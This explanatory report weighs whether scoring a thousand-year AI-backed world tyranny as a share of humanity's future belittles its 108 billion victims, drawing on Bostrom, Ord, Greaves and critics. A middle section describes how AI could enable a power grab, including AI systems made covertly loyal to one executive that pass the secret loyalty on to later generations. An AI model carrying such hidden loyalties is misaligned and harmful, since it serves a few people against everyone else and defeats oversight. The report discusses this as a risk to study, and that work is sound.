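# Whether measuring tyranny as a fraction of humanity's future potential trivializes its victims

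## The dispute and the example used to test it

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the view that the long-term future is the most important feature of today's most important decisions. To compare disasters, many longtermists ask what fraction of the future's total possible value each one would destroy. This report calls this the share measure.

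Measuring tyranny as a fraction of humanity's future potential gives an awkward result. Suppose a dictatorship rules the whole world for a thousand years, ruins the lives of about a hundred billion people and then falls, and humanity recovers completely. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, the dictatorship takes up 0.1% of that time. So it may not count as an existential catastrophe, the longtermists' term for an event that ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. A much milder dictatorship, whose subjects live in comfort, may count as one if it never ends. The dispute is over whether ranking the two regimes this way trivializes the people who lived and died under the harsher one.

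### The terms of the dispute

The puzzle starts with how writers on existential risk define their subject. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's wording, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and repeats Ord's example of a permanent and dystopian dictatorship. Whether a tyranny fits this definition depends on its permanence. Bales says that a few people, companies or states using AI to gather extreme power might destroy humanity's potential if the concentration of power "persists long term".

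A mild but permanent regime could count as an existential catastrophe for a different reason. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats an existential catastrophe as a near-total loss of value, and also argues that a future could be wonderful by present standards and still fall radically short of what people could have achieved. On this view, a comfortable dictatorship could qualify if the best futures are so good that comfort alone captures almost none of their value, which is a large assumption. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a weaker claim that is easier to accept. It says that even under a benevolent dictator the future might be much less good than it could have been, because most people would have no political say and a narrow set of values would shape everything.

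Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes effectively permanent. Usage varies, and whether a thousand-year regime counts depends on the definition. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) allows for a worldwide lock-in of values that eventually ends, but only if it lasts at least millions of years. In this strict sense, a tyranny that falls after a thousand years was never locked in, however hopeless it looked to the people living under it. It would count under the definition in *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of the group Formation Research, which requires only centuries or millennia. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026) offers a definition of a related idea based on what happens to people, in which a few actors use AI to severely disempower a majority in a way that becomes "structurally entrenched".

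Aggregation means adding up the benefits and harms of different people into one total. The share measure relies on it, because valuing a whole future requires combining the lives in it. Totaling the absolute harm of a tyranny (the amount of harm done to the people affected, not divided by anything) is also aggregation. The two approaches differ because only the share measure then divides by everything the future could have held.

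### How a few people could take power and keep it

Every dictator so far has needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the state and workers to pay for it, and any of them could refuse. AI-backed rule is government by one person or a small group who use AI in place of these people. To show how many people large projects need, 80,000 Hours cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million people to run. The leader of a project that size has to persuade many people that it is good, or at least tolerable. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar called this a limit on "how crazy your project can be", and expected AI to remove it.

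*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes conditions that would make it easier to seize power: AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the capabilities most useful in a coup. One generation of AI systems could pass a secret loyalty on to the next. In the example Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours, the chief executive of an AI company has one generation of systems make the next covertly loyal, that generation does the same, and the company eventually sells the resulting systems to the government and the army.

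Most people could also lose power gradually, without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation, and that competition will push decision-makers to do without it. A government that draws its revenue from AI companies has less to gain from keeping its citizens healthy, educated or content.

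Keeping power is a separate problem, and earlier tyrants were bad at it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* attributes the fall of past regimes to some mix of foreign enemies, domestic resistance and succession problems. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four, but the Kim dynasty has ruled North Korea for more than 75.

AI could weaken each of these checks. Surveillance could expose a resistance movement before it grew, and strikes achieve nothing when nobody needs the strikers' labour. A world government has no foreign enemies. Finnveden and colleagues describe how a ruler's aims could survive succession. AI systems would hold the aims, with copies in many places and error correction to keep them intact. For hard or unfamiliar decisions, the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original system, whose values would have had no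 time to shift.

A regime would probably need several of these changes at once. The evidence on succession alone is mixed, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. The economist Bryan Caplan regards succession as by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, while an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

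Rule of this kind could outlast every earlier dictatorship and still end. Finnveden and colleagues argue that extreme stability is feasible, not that it is likely, and they concede that they cannot rule out every way the goals of AI systems might drift. A dictator might also choose to cede power, as MacAskill points out in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He also describes how rulers might stretch a short hold on power into a long one, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. The essay presents this as a route to indefinite rule, but each extension could fail. If the periods kept doubling, the regime would pass its thousandth year during the seventh, and if it collapsed then, the tyranny would have been very long but finite.

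The probabilities are largely guesswork. 80,000 Hours' profile of stable totalitarianism reports a "highly simplified calculation" that puts the chance below 1%. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a late November 2026 post by the pseudonymous nonplus, gives about 23% for fewer than 25 people ending up in control of humanity's future, and attributes most of that risk to routes that involve a head of government. The estimates cover different scenarios. The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend, and it includes kindly controllers as well as cruel ones. The lower figure is the chance that a totalitarian regime emerges, dominates much of the world and then entrenches itself. Neither is an estimate for a tyranny that lasts a thousand years and then ends.

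### The thousand-year case

The running example is a thought experiment with round numbers. An AI-backed world tyranny rules a constant population of 8 billion people, each of whom lives for 80 years. The regime lasts 1,000 years, then ends, and humanity recovers fully.

A life-year is one year lived by one person, so the total lived under the regime is

8 × 10⁹ people × 1,000 years = 8 × 10¹² life-years.

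The head-count takes one more step. A constant population of 8 billion with 80-year lives needs 100 million births a year to replace the people who die. Over a thousand years that makes 10¹¹ births, and the 8 billion already alive on the first day come on top:

8 × 10⁹ + 10¹¹ = 1.08 × 10¹¹ people, or 108 billion.

Of the 108 billion people who live under the tyranny, 92 billion are born and die under it. Another 8 billion are already alive when it begins, and 8 billion are still alive when it falls. If ages are evenly spread, these 16 billion people live under the regime for an average of 40 years each.

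If we assume 60-year lives, the head-count rises to about 141 billion because people replace one another faster, but the total number of life-years stays the same. Anyone measuring the tyranny's harm has to decide whether the head-count, the life-years, or both matter.

One of the case's two stipulations is that the rule is harsh enough to ruin lives, whatever form the suffering takes. AI-backed rule need not be this harsh. 80,000 Hours allows that a ruler with nothing to fear would have less reason to torture dissidents or restrict speech, and that the population might even be rich. Forethought expects that the subjects of such a dictatorship would more likely endorse it, because their rulers would have designed them to. A regime with contented subjects raises hard questions of its own, but it would be a poor test of whether a measure trivializes suffering.

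The other stipulation, full recovery, is the less realistic of the two. A real regime might leave behind exhausted resources, lost knowledge, or a population bred to be loyal, and any of these could delay or permanently lower what came afterwards. The share measure would then show a larger loss because of the damage to later centuries, even though the people who lived under the regime had suffered no more. Stipulating full recovery removes that later damage, so almost everything wrong with the tyranny is what it did to the people who lived under it. The example should therefore reveal whether the share measure overlooks victims.

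### Three things "trivializes" can mean

Someone who accuses the share measure of trivializing those 108 billion people might mean that its result is false, because a score near zero implies that the harm was small when it was enormous. This objection is fair if the score measures the harm to the victims, since the score is then plainly wrong. If it measures the loss to the future as a whole, it may be correct and still leave out what matters most about the tyranny. Definitions and arithmetic can settle much of this without any study of how people behave.

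The complaint might instead be about the people who use the measure. A grant-maker who works for years with tables in which a thousand-year tyranny rounds to zero might gradually stop thinking of the tyranny as terrible, even if they could still explain that the tables show only lost potential. This is a claim about psychology and institutions, so no definition can prove or refute it.

The complaint with the most at stake is about the decisions the share measure could lead to. Suppose that a policy would make human extinction slightly less likely and a thousand-year tyranny much more likely. An official who looks only at the share of the future at risk may adopt it, and 108 billion people may suffer as a result. But the official's choice depends on a rule for acting as well as a measure of outcomes, and a person can accept either without the other. MacAskill, for instance, writes about how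 to bring about good outcomes but disclaims the view that people should always maximize the good, whatever the means. A longtermist could rank the tyranny low on the share measure, regard it as an atrocity and refuse the policy. An official who had never heard of the share measure and simply added up absolute harm might also sacrifice the same 108 billion people to spare a larger number.

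## How a tyranny is measured as a share of the future

### Severity, scope and permanence

Bostrom (2002) introduced the concept of existential risk in *Existential Risks*, which classifies disasters by scope and intensity. Scope is the number of people at risk, and can be personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly each of those people is affected, and can be endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable disaster or cope with it. A terminal disaster kills them or cripples them irreversibly, leaving them little chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. A life sentence in prison is terminal for one person, and genocide or permanent enslavement is terminal for a group. An existential risk is the risk of a disaster that is both global and terminal.

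Bostrom's example of a temporary tyranny is a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. He calls it "extremely horrible" but still classes it as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. He adds that such a regime could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups, and that an endurable disaster may still be serious and unacceptable.

The thousand-year case also belongs in two places on this grid, because a harm is permanent for a person if it lasts until death, but permanent for humanity only if it lasts until the end of history. The tyranny is endurable for humanity, since it ends and humanity recovers completely. It is terminal, as a life sentence is, for the 92 billion people who are born and die under it.

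*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revised the grid so that permanence for humanity falls under scope instead of severity. Severity now runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in a person's quality of life. Scope now extends past "global" to "trans-generational" (many generations) and "pan-generational" (all or almost all future generations). An existential catastrophe is crushing and pan-generational. The thousand-year tyranny is just as crushing and differs only in scope, because it ruins about forty generations instead of nearly all of them.

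In a footnote to the 2013 paper, Bostrom mentions a possible further step on the severity axis, "hellish severity", for conditions much worse than death or nonexistence, but he does not explore it. A regime that tortured its subjects would belong in this category.

He does discuss futures that are "dismally and irremediably flawed", a category that would include a permanent tyranny with advanced technology. Such a future realizes only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can feasibly fix it later. One of his examples is a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, surrounded by powerful technology that nobody uses. He counts this as an existential catastrophe "if not reversed", so a later recovery would take it out of the category, however miserable the people had been.

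### How much of the future has to be lost

A grid shows that one disaster is worse than another, but not by how much. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys definitions that quantify the difference. One defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The value of the future is the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. "Large" is deliberately vague, and Greaves regards both 50% and 90% as reasonable thresholds.

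If the threshold is 50%, the population stays at 8 billion, and the regime reduces the value of life to nothing, the thousand-year tyranny would qualify only if humanity had less than 2,000 years left when it began.

Nobody can apply this definition with certainty until history is over. Greaves imagines a worldwide totalitarian takeover, made possible by AI, that looks almost certain to be permanent. People alive at the time would naturally call it an existential catastrophe. If the dictatorship then turned out to be short-lived, they would have been wrong. Her alternative uses expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

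E[V] − E[V after C] > α × (E[V] − E[V after X]),

where V is the total value, X is immediate painless extinction and α is the threshold fraction. The takeover can now count as an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, whatever follows.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already proposed a definition of this kind and tested it on tyrannies. In one of their examples, a totalitarian regime rules the Earth for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. Cotton-Barratt and Ord place the existential catastrophe at the start of the regime. The people living under it might have exactly the same lives as the people in the thousand-year case, but the two tyrannies are classified differently because of what happens after they end.

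In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's other example, a dictatorship takes over and humanity has a slight chance of escape, which Greaves sets at about 1% in her own version. Suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it, this future is worth 100 units, and a permanent dictatorship would be worth nothing. The takeover cuts the expected value from 100 to about 1, which is an existential catastrophe on any reasonable threshold. If the regime falls after a thousand years, the value rises to 99.9. Cotton-Barratt and Ord treat such an escape as a second event, an "existential eucatastrophe", which balances out the first.

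The thousand-year tyranny can therefore be an existential catastrophe in prospect and a negligible loss in hindsight. Its victims have little effect on either assessment. The loss during the regime's thousand years is the 0.1 units that are never recovered. Nearly all of the other 99 units belong to later generations, who were at risk of living under the regime but escaped it.

A sufficiently terrible event could meet the definition without lasting long. Greaves describes a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live under constant torture. They outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200, when the world returns to normal. This could reduce expected value as much as extinction would, so the definition includes it. She suggests that people who want to focus on realistic dangers might add a requirement of permanence to exclude such cases.

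The best-known definition uses the word "potential" instead of expected value. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". One such set is an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* reports that he leaves the threshold vague but requires that the greater part of humanity's potential is gone and very little remains. He also allows for a remote chance of recovery. Greaves argues that this allowance rules out the simplest reading of "potential", which is the value of the best future still possible. If there is any chance of overthrowing a dictatorship, the best future is still possible, so on that reading no potential has been lost. She concludes that "potential" is best understood as expected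 value.

### A tyranny as a dip in a curve

The clearest picture of the share measure comes from Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws a graph with time on the horizontal axis and v(t), the value of humanity at each moment, on the vertical axis. The total value of the future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 (now) to t = τ (the end of humanity).

On a classical utilitarian theory, the height of the curve at any moment is all the happiness in the world at that time minus all the suffering. Other theories can use the same graph, and might lower the curve for inequality or raise it for knowledge and art. The graph requires only that value is roughly quantitative and that each part of it belongs to a particular time, so that the parts can be added up. Ord acknowledges that it leaves out anything in morality that is unrelated to value, such as personal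 freedoms and unbreakable rules. A theory could lower the curve because unfree people live worse lives, but the graph cannot represent the claim that nobody may rule them this way.

A temporary tyranny is a dip. If v*(t) is the height of the curve under the regime, the loss is the area between the two curves:

loss = ∫ [v(t) − v*(t)] dt, from t = 0 to t = 1,000 years.

The dip gets larger if the regime is crueller, rules more people or lasts longer. A longer future enlarges V but not the dip, so the dip becomes a smaller fraction of V. Ord suggests calling a change "lasting" if it persists for at least a tenth of humanity's future, though he concedes that any exact cut-off is arbitrary. By that standard, the thousand-year tyranny is lasting only if humanity's future is no longer than 10,000 years.

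The calculation also depends on what "full recovery" means. In the thousand-year case, the curve returns to the height it would have reached without the tyranny. A regime might instead freeze progress, so that humanity resumes where it left off, a thousand years late. Ord analyses short delays with the same graph, and extending his reasoning to a thousand-year delay gives two very different results.

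If humanity has a fixed end date, set for example by the ageing of the sun, it loses the last thousand years of its history to the delay. Those years could be far more valuable than ours, so the loss could be far larger than the dip. If the end date also moves back by a thousand years, humanity still gets every good year it would have had, plus a thousand years of tyranny. Those extra years reduce the total if they are worse than nothing, but if they are even slightly better than nothing, they increase it, and the measure counts a thousand years of tyranny as an improvement. That is hard to accept, and it depends on an assumption about the date of human extinction, which has no bearing on how the regime treats anyone.

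### The share for the thousand-year case

Turning the dip into a fraction requires a figure for the whole future. Bostrom offers several. He assumes for simplicity that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place. For his most cautious figure, he supposes that a billion people live on Earth for a billion years, which gives 10¹⁸ life-years. If humans settle the reachable universe, his lower bound is 10³⁴ life-years. If most future minds run on computers, it is 10⁵⁴ years of subjective experience.

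The tyranny covers 8 × 10¹² life-years. Counting every one of them as a total loss gives these shares:

| Assumed future | Total life-years | Share lost to the tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people for a million years | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 10⁻³ (0.1%) |
| 1 billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10³⁴ | 8 × 10⁻²² |
| Minds running on computers | 10⁵⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁴² |

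The share falls by 36 orders of magnitude from Bostrom's smallest total to his largest, while the lives of the 108 billion people stay the same. Shares from different rows cannot be compared. One year of one person's life is 10⁻¹⁸ of the Earth-only future, about 10²³ times the entire tyranny's share in the bottom row.

The table ignores how bad life under the regime is. A depth factor, d, puts this back. Let a good year of life be worth 1 and a year under the regime be worth w, so that d = 1 − w. If N is the number of life-years in the future, each worth 1, then

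share = d × (8 × 10¹²) / N.

If the regime's subjects keep 40% of the value of a good life, d is 0.6. If their lives are worth nothing, d is 1, as in the table. If their lives are worse than nothing, d is greater than 1. For example, a year that cancels out two good years has w = −2 and d = 3. Bostrom's footnote on hellish severity does not explore values of d above 1.

Suffering therefore counts in proportion to how bad it is, but plausible amounts barely affect the result. For the tyranny to offset half the value of the Earth-only future, d would have to be 62,500, meaning that each year under the regime would cancel out more than 62,000 good ones. To offset half of the largest total, d would have to be about 6 × 10⁴⁰. Uncertainty about the size of the future affects the result far more than anything we could learn about the regime.

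Dividing two losses by the same total does not change their ratio. In the Earth-only future, extinction means losing 125,000 times as many life-years as the tyranny does, and its share is also 125,000 times as large. The tyranny looks small beside extinction because the loss from extinction includes a billion years of lives that never begin. Someone who rejects the comparison has to object to counting those missing lives as losses on a par with ruined ones, or to adding them up, and not just to the fraction.

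Dividing a loss by the size of the future affects how it ranks against other losses when that size is uncertain. Suppose the future is equally likely to hold 10¹³ life-years or 10¹⁸. The tyranny takes 80% of the smaller future and 0.0008% of the larger one, for an average share of about 40%. A second disaster would destroy 1% of the future, whatever its size. By average share, the tyranny is forty times worse. By expected life-years, the 1% loss is about 625 times worse, because nearly all the expected life-years are in the larger future. Greaves's formula compares an expected loss with an expected total, so it gives the second ranking. Anyone who reports a tyranny's share has to say whether they divided before or after averaging, because that choice can affect the ranking more than any fact about the tyranny.

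### Where the fraction breaks down

If the future is infinitely valuable, every finite loss is a zero share of it, so a thousand-year tyranny, a million-year tyranny and a mild headache all score the same. Bostrom notes that infinite values raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value, and sets those problems aside. Averaging does not help, because removing a thousand good years from an endless run of them leaves the average unchanged.

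Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, proposes a repair that uses the hyperreals, a number system that adds infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to the ordinary ones. An endless future worth 1 unit a year has the infinite value ω. Without its first unit, it is worth ω − 1, which is smaller. By the same method, a future that loses 1,000 units to a tyranny is worth ω − 1,000. The loss is still 1,000 units, and its share of the future is 1,000/ω, infinitely small but greater than zero. A tyranny that lasts twice as long has exactly twice the share.

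This is an improvement because the measure again distinguishes a world with the tyranny from one without it. But it gives the victims no more weight against extinction. A probability p of losing the whole future is an expected loss of p × ω, which exceeds any finite loss for any ordinary p above zero, even one in a trillion trillion. Ord also acknowledges that he has no principled reason for choosing ω as the unit, and that some infinite sums depend on arbitrary choices in how the hyperreals are constructed.

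Ord shows that the expected value of the future can be infinite even if humanity is certain to die out. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant r, humanity can expect to last 1/r years. Suppose we do not know r and consider every value between zero and some maximum equally likely. The average of 1/r over that range is infinite, because the values of r close to zero contribute without limit, so humanity's expected lifespan is infinite. This is a problem for definitions based on expected value, including the one that Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed. Some economists avoid it by discounting future value, an approach Ord rejects.

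The fraction also fails when the future's net value is close to zero or negative. If the future held 10¹⁸ life-years' worth of good and almost as much bad, for a net value of only 10¹³, the loss from the thousand-year tyranny would equal 80% of the future's value. The tyranny would then count as an existential catastrophe on a 50% threshold, though nothing about it had changed. If the good and the bad cancel out exactly, the calculation divides by zero. If the bad outweighs the good, the share turns negative, and the tyranny's harm looks like a gain.

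Greaves's formula gives absurd results in that situation. The right-hand side becomes negative, so even a loss of zero exceeds it, and dropping a teacup counts as an existential catastrophe. She is aware that her definitions depend on extinction being very bad. Some people doubt that it is, because they give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, because of what humans do to other animals, or because they hold a person-affecting view. She expects many of them would still want to call a totalitarian takeover an existential catastrophe, and says they would need a different benchmark. Bostrom's account of extinction likewise implicitly assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. The share measure is therefore least dependable for the people most worried about tyranny, because anyone who thinks the future may well be full of tyrannies has a particular reason to doubt such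 assumptions.

### Three uses of the share

Writers use the share to classify events, to set priorities and to say how bad something is. Whether it is a good tool depends on which of these they are doing.

Measuring a tyranny as a share of the future works reasonably well for classification, as long as the future has a positive and finite value. Researchers who study threats to humanity's whole future need some way to define their subject, and a threshold provides one. Excluding the thousand-year tyranny from the category implies no more about its importance than excluding a murder from the category of genocide. Convergence Analysis explicitly reminds readers that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant.

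To set priorities, a funder also needs to know how likely each disaster is and how much their money would change its probability. Bostrom included both in his account of how serious a risk is. On the Earth-only total, with d = 1, cutting the tyranny's probability by one percentage point is worth as much as cutting the probability of extinction by 8 in 100 million. Even by this measure, a funder with a good plan against tyranny and none against extinction should back the plan against tyranny. On the largest total, though, the equivalent cut in extinction risk is 8 in 10⁴⁴, so almost any plan that might reduce extinction risk would take priority.

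Classification can also set priorities without anyone having argued for them. If a foundation funds only work on existential risk, it will not fund efforts to prevent a regime that falls outside the definition, however likely or preventable that regime is. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers study existential risk, warns that abstract and ambiguous definitions often mask moral assumptions, which can distort which risks get prioritised. The share measure contains several such assumptions, including the size of the future and the value of lives that have not begun. A reader who sees only the label "non-existential" cannot tell which assumptions produced it.

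The share is the wrong measure of how bad the tyranny is for the people living under it. Suppose that the day after the regime falls, an asteroid that nobody could have stopped wipes out humanity. Measured from the day the regime took power, the tyranny filled all of humanity's future, so its share is 100%. Without the asteroid, its share is eight in a million or less on any of Bostrom's totals. The victims were all dead or free before the asteroid arrived, so it cannot have changed what the regime did to them.

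Longtermists can accept that a tyranny does great harm even if that harm is a small share of humanity's future potential. Ord writes that relatively small changes to the future "may still matter a great deal in absolute terms". Greaves says that the direct harm of a catastrophe such as a totalitarian takeover is "large by any normal standards", although it is not the main reason for calling the event existential.

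Greaves also objects to making human extinction look small by comparing it with a larger total. If the universe contains other civilizations, the end of humanity might destroy only a tiny fraction of all value. She replies that what matters is the "absolute value loss", not the proportion lost "in some grand cosmic sense", and she leaves unrelated aliens out of the total. The victims of a thousand-year tyranny could make the same reply when someone measures their suffering against the rest of human history. Greaves stops at humanity's future because she wants to pick out events about as bad as human extinction. That is a reason to use the total to classify events, but not to tell the victims that little was lost.

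## The charge that the measure belittles victims

### Torres and Singer

In a 2021 essay for the magazine Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Émile Torres, a former visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accused longtermists of belittling the victims of history. Torres writes that they "trivialize past atrocities like WWII (and the Holocaust)" and give themselves a "moral excuse" to minimize comparable atrocities in the future. Torres thinks the trivializing already happens in the way longtermists write about the past, and worries about what the excuse might lead them to permit.

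Torres supports the charge by comparing the 40 million civilian deaths in the Second World War with the 10⁵⁸ people who, on one of Bostrom's estimates, could someday live in computer simulations. It would take trillions upon trillions of such wars to approach the loss of all those lives. Torres also likens the war dead to a grain of sand beside Mount Everest, using a far lower estimate of 10¹⁸ future people on Earth. The 108 billion people in the thousand-year case would be about one in nine million of that total.

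Torres had made the case at greater length earlier that year in a short book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?* In an online discussion with readers, Torres said the book's target was "Bostromism", the set of value claims that runs through Bostrom's work. Torres identified its two main ingredients as total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and transhumanism, the aim of transcending the human condition through technology. Torres added that Bostrom has hugely influenced today's leading longtermists. However, it is easier to show that one author's phrasing is callous than to show that anyone who measures a tyranny by its share of the future must be callous.

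The philosopher Peter Singer took up the point that October in *The Hinge of History* (2021), an article for Project Syndicate. Singer is a utilitarian, so he does not object to adding up benefits and harms. He credits Torres with the observation that viewing present problems in terms of existential risk can "shrink those problems to almost nothing", while providing a rationale for almost anything that improves humanity's odds of spreading beyond Earth. He adds that he is not suggesting any present longtermist would condone atrocities. He advises people who want to reduce the risk of extinction to favour methods that also help those alive now and in the near future.

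Singer's version of the charge is milder than Torres's. He describes how a perspective can affect the person who adopts it, and he does not say that longtermists hold false beliefs about past victims. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, makes a charge closer to Torres's, accusing longtermists of letting the sheer number of prospective people "drown out current moral problems".

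### Bostrom's words in context

Much of the evidence for the charge comes from Bostrom's choice of words. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom uses the phrase "mere ripples" while explaining why people are badly prepared for existential risks. Humanity has learned by trial and error to manage hazards such as dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents, earthquakes, epidemics and two world wars, but nobody can learn from extinction that way. Bostrom then writes that, "tragic as such events are to the people immediately affected", even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Torres's quotation is fair because it includes the acknowledgment that these events are tragic.

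Bostrom's next sentence, which Torres does not quote, supports the charge better. In it, Bostrom writes that these disasters did not determine the long-term fate of the species and "haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness". His own evidence makes the claim about humanity's fate doubtful. Two paragraphs later he names the first atomic bomb test as the first human-made existential risk, and the bomb was a product of the Second World War.

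Bostrom's claim about suffering is worse, because he gives no figures for it and it can only be true if "significantly" means "as a fraction of all the suffering and happiness there has ever been". In absolute terms, the two world wars added an enormous amount of suffering. He treats a small fraction as a small amount without telling the reader, which is very close to what Torres accuses longtermists of doing.

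Torres's other main quotation comes from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which distinguishes extinction from disasters that humanity could recover from, such as a pandemic that kills 95% of people. Bostrom calls a recoverable collapse of civilization "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", echoing Neil Armstrong's words on the moon. The Current Affairs essay ends the quotation there. Bostrom goes on to say that an existential catastrophe differs in kind from a "mere" collapse (the quotation marks are his), but that people should "perhaps" take the same attitude to both and regard them as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

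Leaving this sentence out was unfair to Bostrom, because it is about the point in dispute, the attitude people should take to a massacre that humanity survives. But it does not settle the dispute in his favour. Its "perhaps" is weak, and in 2013 he calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. It is hard to regard two outcomes as both unimaginably bad while trading one against the other at that rate.

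That calculation comes from the paper in which Bostrom used a graph of world population over the last century to show how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than anything in living memory. He points out that the Holocaust, the world wars and the Spanish flu "scarcely register" on the graph, so imagining something slightly worse than these doesn't convey the scale of such a catastrophe. He then says that the graph doesn't show what makes an existential catastrophe so bad either, which is that it would destroy the future, whether or not population suddenly dropped.

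To explain this, he quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second would end human history.

A population graph is a poor guide to how bad an event was. It records how many people are alive, so births in one place cancel out murders in another. The thousand-year tyranny would not show up on it, because the population stays at 8 billion throughout, just as it would if everyone were free. Ord's curve, which tracks the value of people's lives, would at least show a dip. Bostrom chose the graph to give readers a sense of scale and does not claim that population measures badness, but some readers will take it as a comment on the Holocaust.

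The tone of the 2013 paper makes the charge harder to answer. Bostrom gives saving a billion lives as an example of an "ordinary" good, and warns against frittering away altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". According to Torres, Singer called this "harsh language" in 2015 when discussing how it applied to helping the global poor. Critics tend not to quote Bostrom's statement in the same paper that there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe.

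### Belfield's reply

Haydn Belfield, who also works on existential risk, answered the short book in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* (2021). He concedes that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argues that Ord, Greaves, MacAskill and others have since restated longtermism in a way that avoids them. It no longer depends on total utilitarianism, because Ord also connects it with virtue ethics, conservatism and obligations to the past. It also doesn't need simulated minds, because there will still be trillions of future people if humanity stays on Earth and lasts only as long as an average mammal species.

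Belfield also rejects trading human lives for tiny changes in probability. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thinks that good policies, such as robust arms control, could reduce existential risk by 1–10%.

This is a good answer on priorities, since someone who can cut the risk of extinction by a whole percentage point is not neglecting living people for the sake of a billionth of a billionth. It is a weaker answer on belittling. Even if humanity stays on Earth and lasts only a million years, the tyranny's share of the future is 0.1%, and a critic who thinks that figure insults 108 billion people will object to it about as much as to a smaller one. Belfield also does not discuss the "mere ripples" sentence, although it gave the book its title.

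The charge still has some force against the later writers. Torres quotes a paper in which Greaves and MacAskill write that, when evaluating actions, we can often "simply ignore" the effects of the first 100 or even 1,000 years, at least to begin with, and that short-run effects are "little more than tie-breakers". This is a shortcut for finding the action with the best expected results, and it implies nothing about how bad the ignored effects are. But the tyranny in the running example lasts 1,000 years, so an evaluator who took the shortcut would initially leave out all of it, and would then consider its 108 billion ruined lives only to break a tie.

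Torres's charge holds only in a narrower form than the original. Bostrom sometimes wrote as if a small fraction were a small amount, and at least one joke about mass death was in poor taste. Ord and Greaves are more careful, as their remarks on absolute harm show. This evidence doesn't settle whether the fault lies in the measure or only in how people have written about it.

### Whether a small share implies a small harm

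Dividing a harm by a larger number does not reduce the harm. A murder takes 1% of the population in a village of 100 people and 0.00001% in a city of ten million, but nobody thinks the victim in the city lost less. A reader of Torres's post about the short book made the same point in reply to the "mere ripples" chapter, writing that some things are bigger than others, which doesn't mean the smaller things aren't bad.

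Greaves faced a similar worry when she wrote that human extinction would probably be a far greater loss than the extinction of any other species on Earth. In a footnote, she says that she does not mean to belittle the conservation of other species, since her claim is comparative. Her reply about alien civilizations relies on the same idea, that adding to the total does not make the loss any smaller.

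The first version of the complaint, that the measure gives a false result, fails as long as people read the result only as a share of the future's value. It may be true that the tyranny destroyed a tiny part of that value, but it does not follow that the tyranny did little harm, which is false. Still, many people find that inference very natural, and carelessness may not be the only reason.

In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, Kahane (2013) asks why the size of the universe makes people feel that human life doesn't matter, and he answers by distinguishing value from significance. A thing's intrinsic value depends only on what the thing itself is like. If pain is bad because of how it feels, then an hour of agony is exactly as bad in an infinite universe as in a tiny one. Significance is about how much attention and concern a thing merits, which also depends on what else is being considered.

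One of his examples is a stain on your suit. If you witness a terrible tragedy, it would be wrong to keep fretting about the stain, although it is no smaller than before. Another is a tragic incident that gets several pages in the Didcot Gazette, a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire and no mention in the annals of England.

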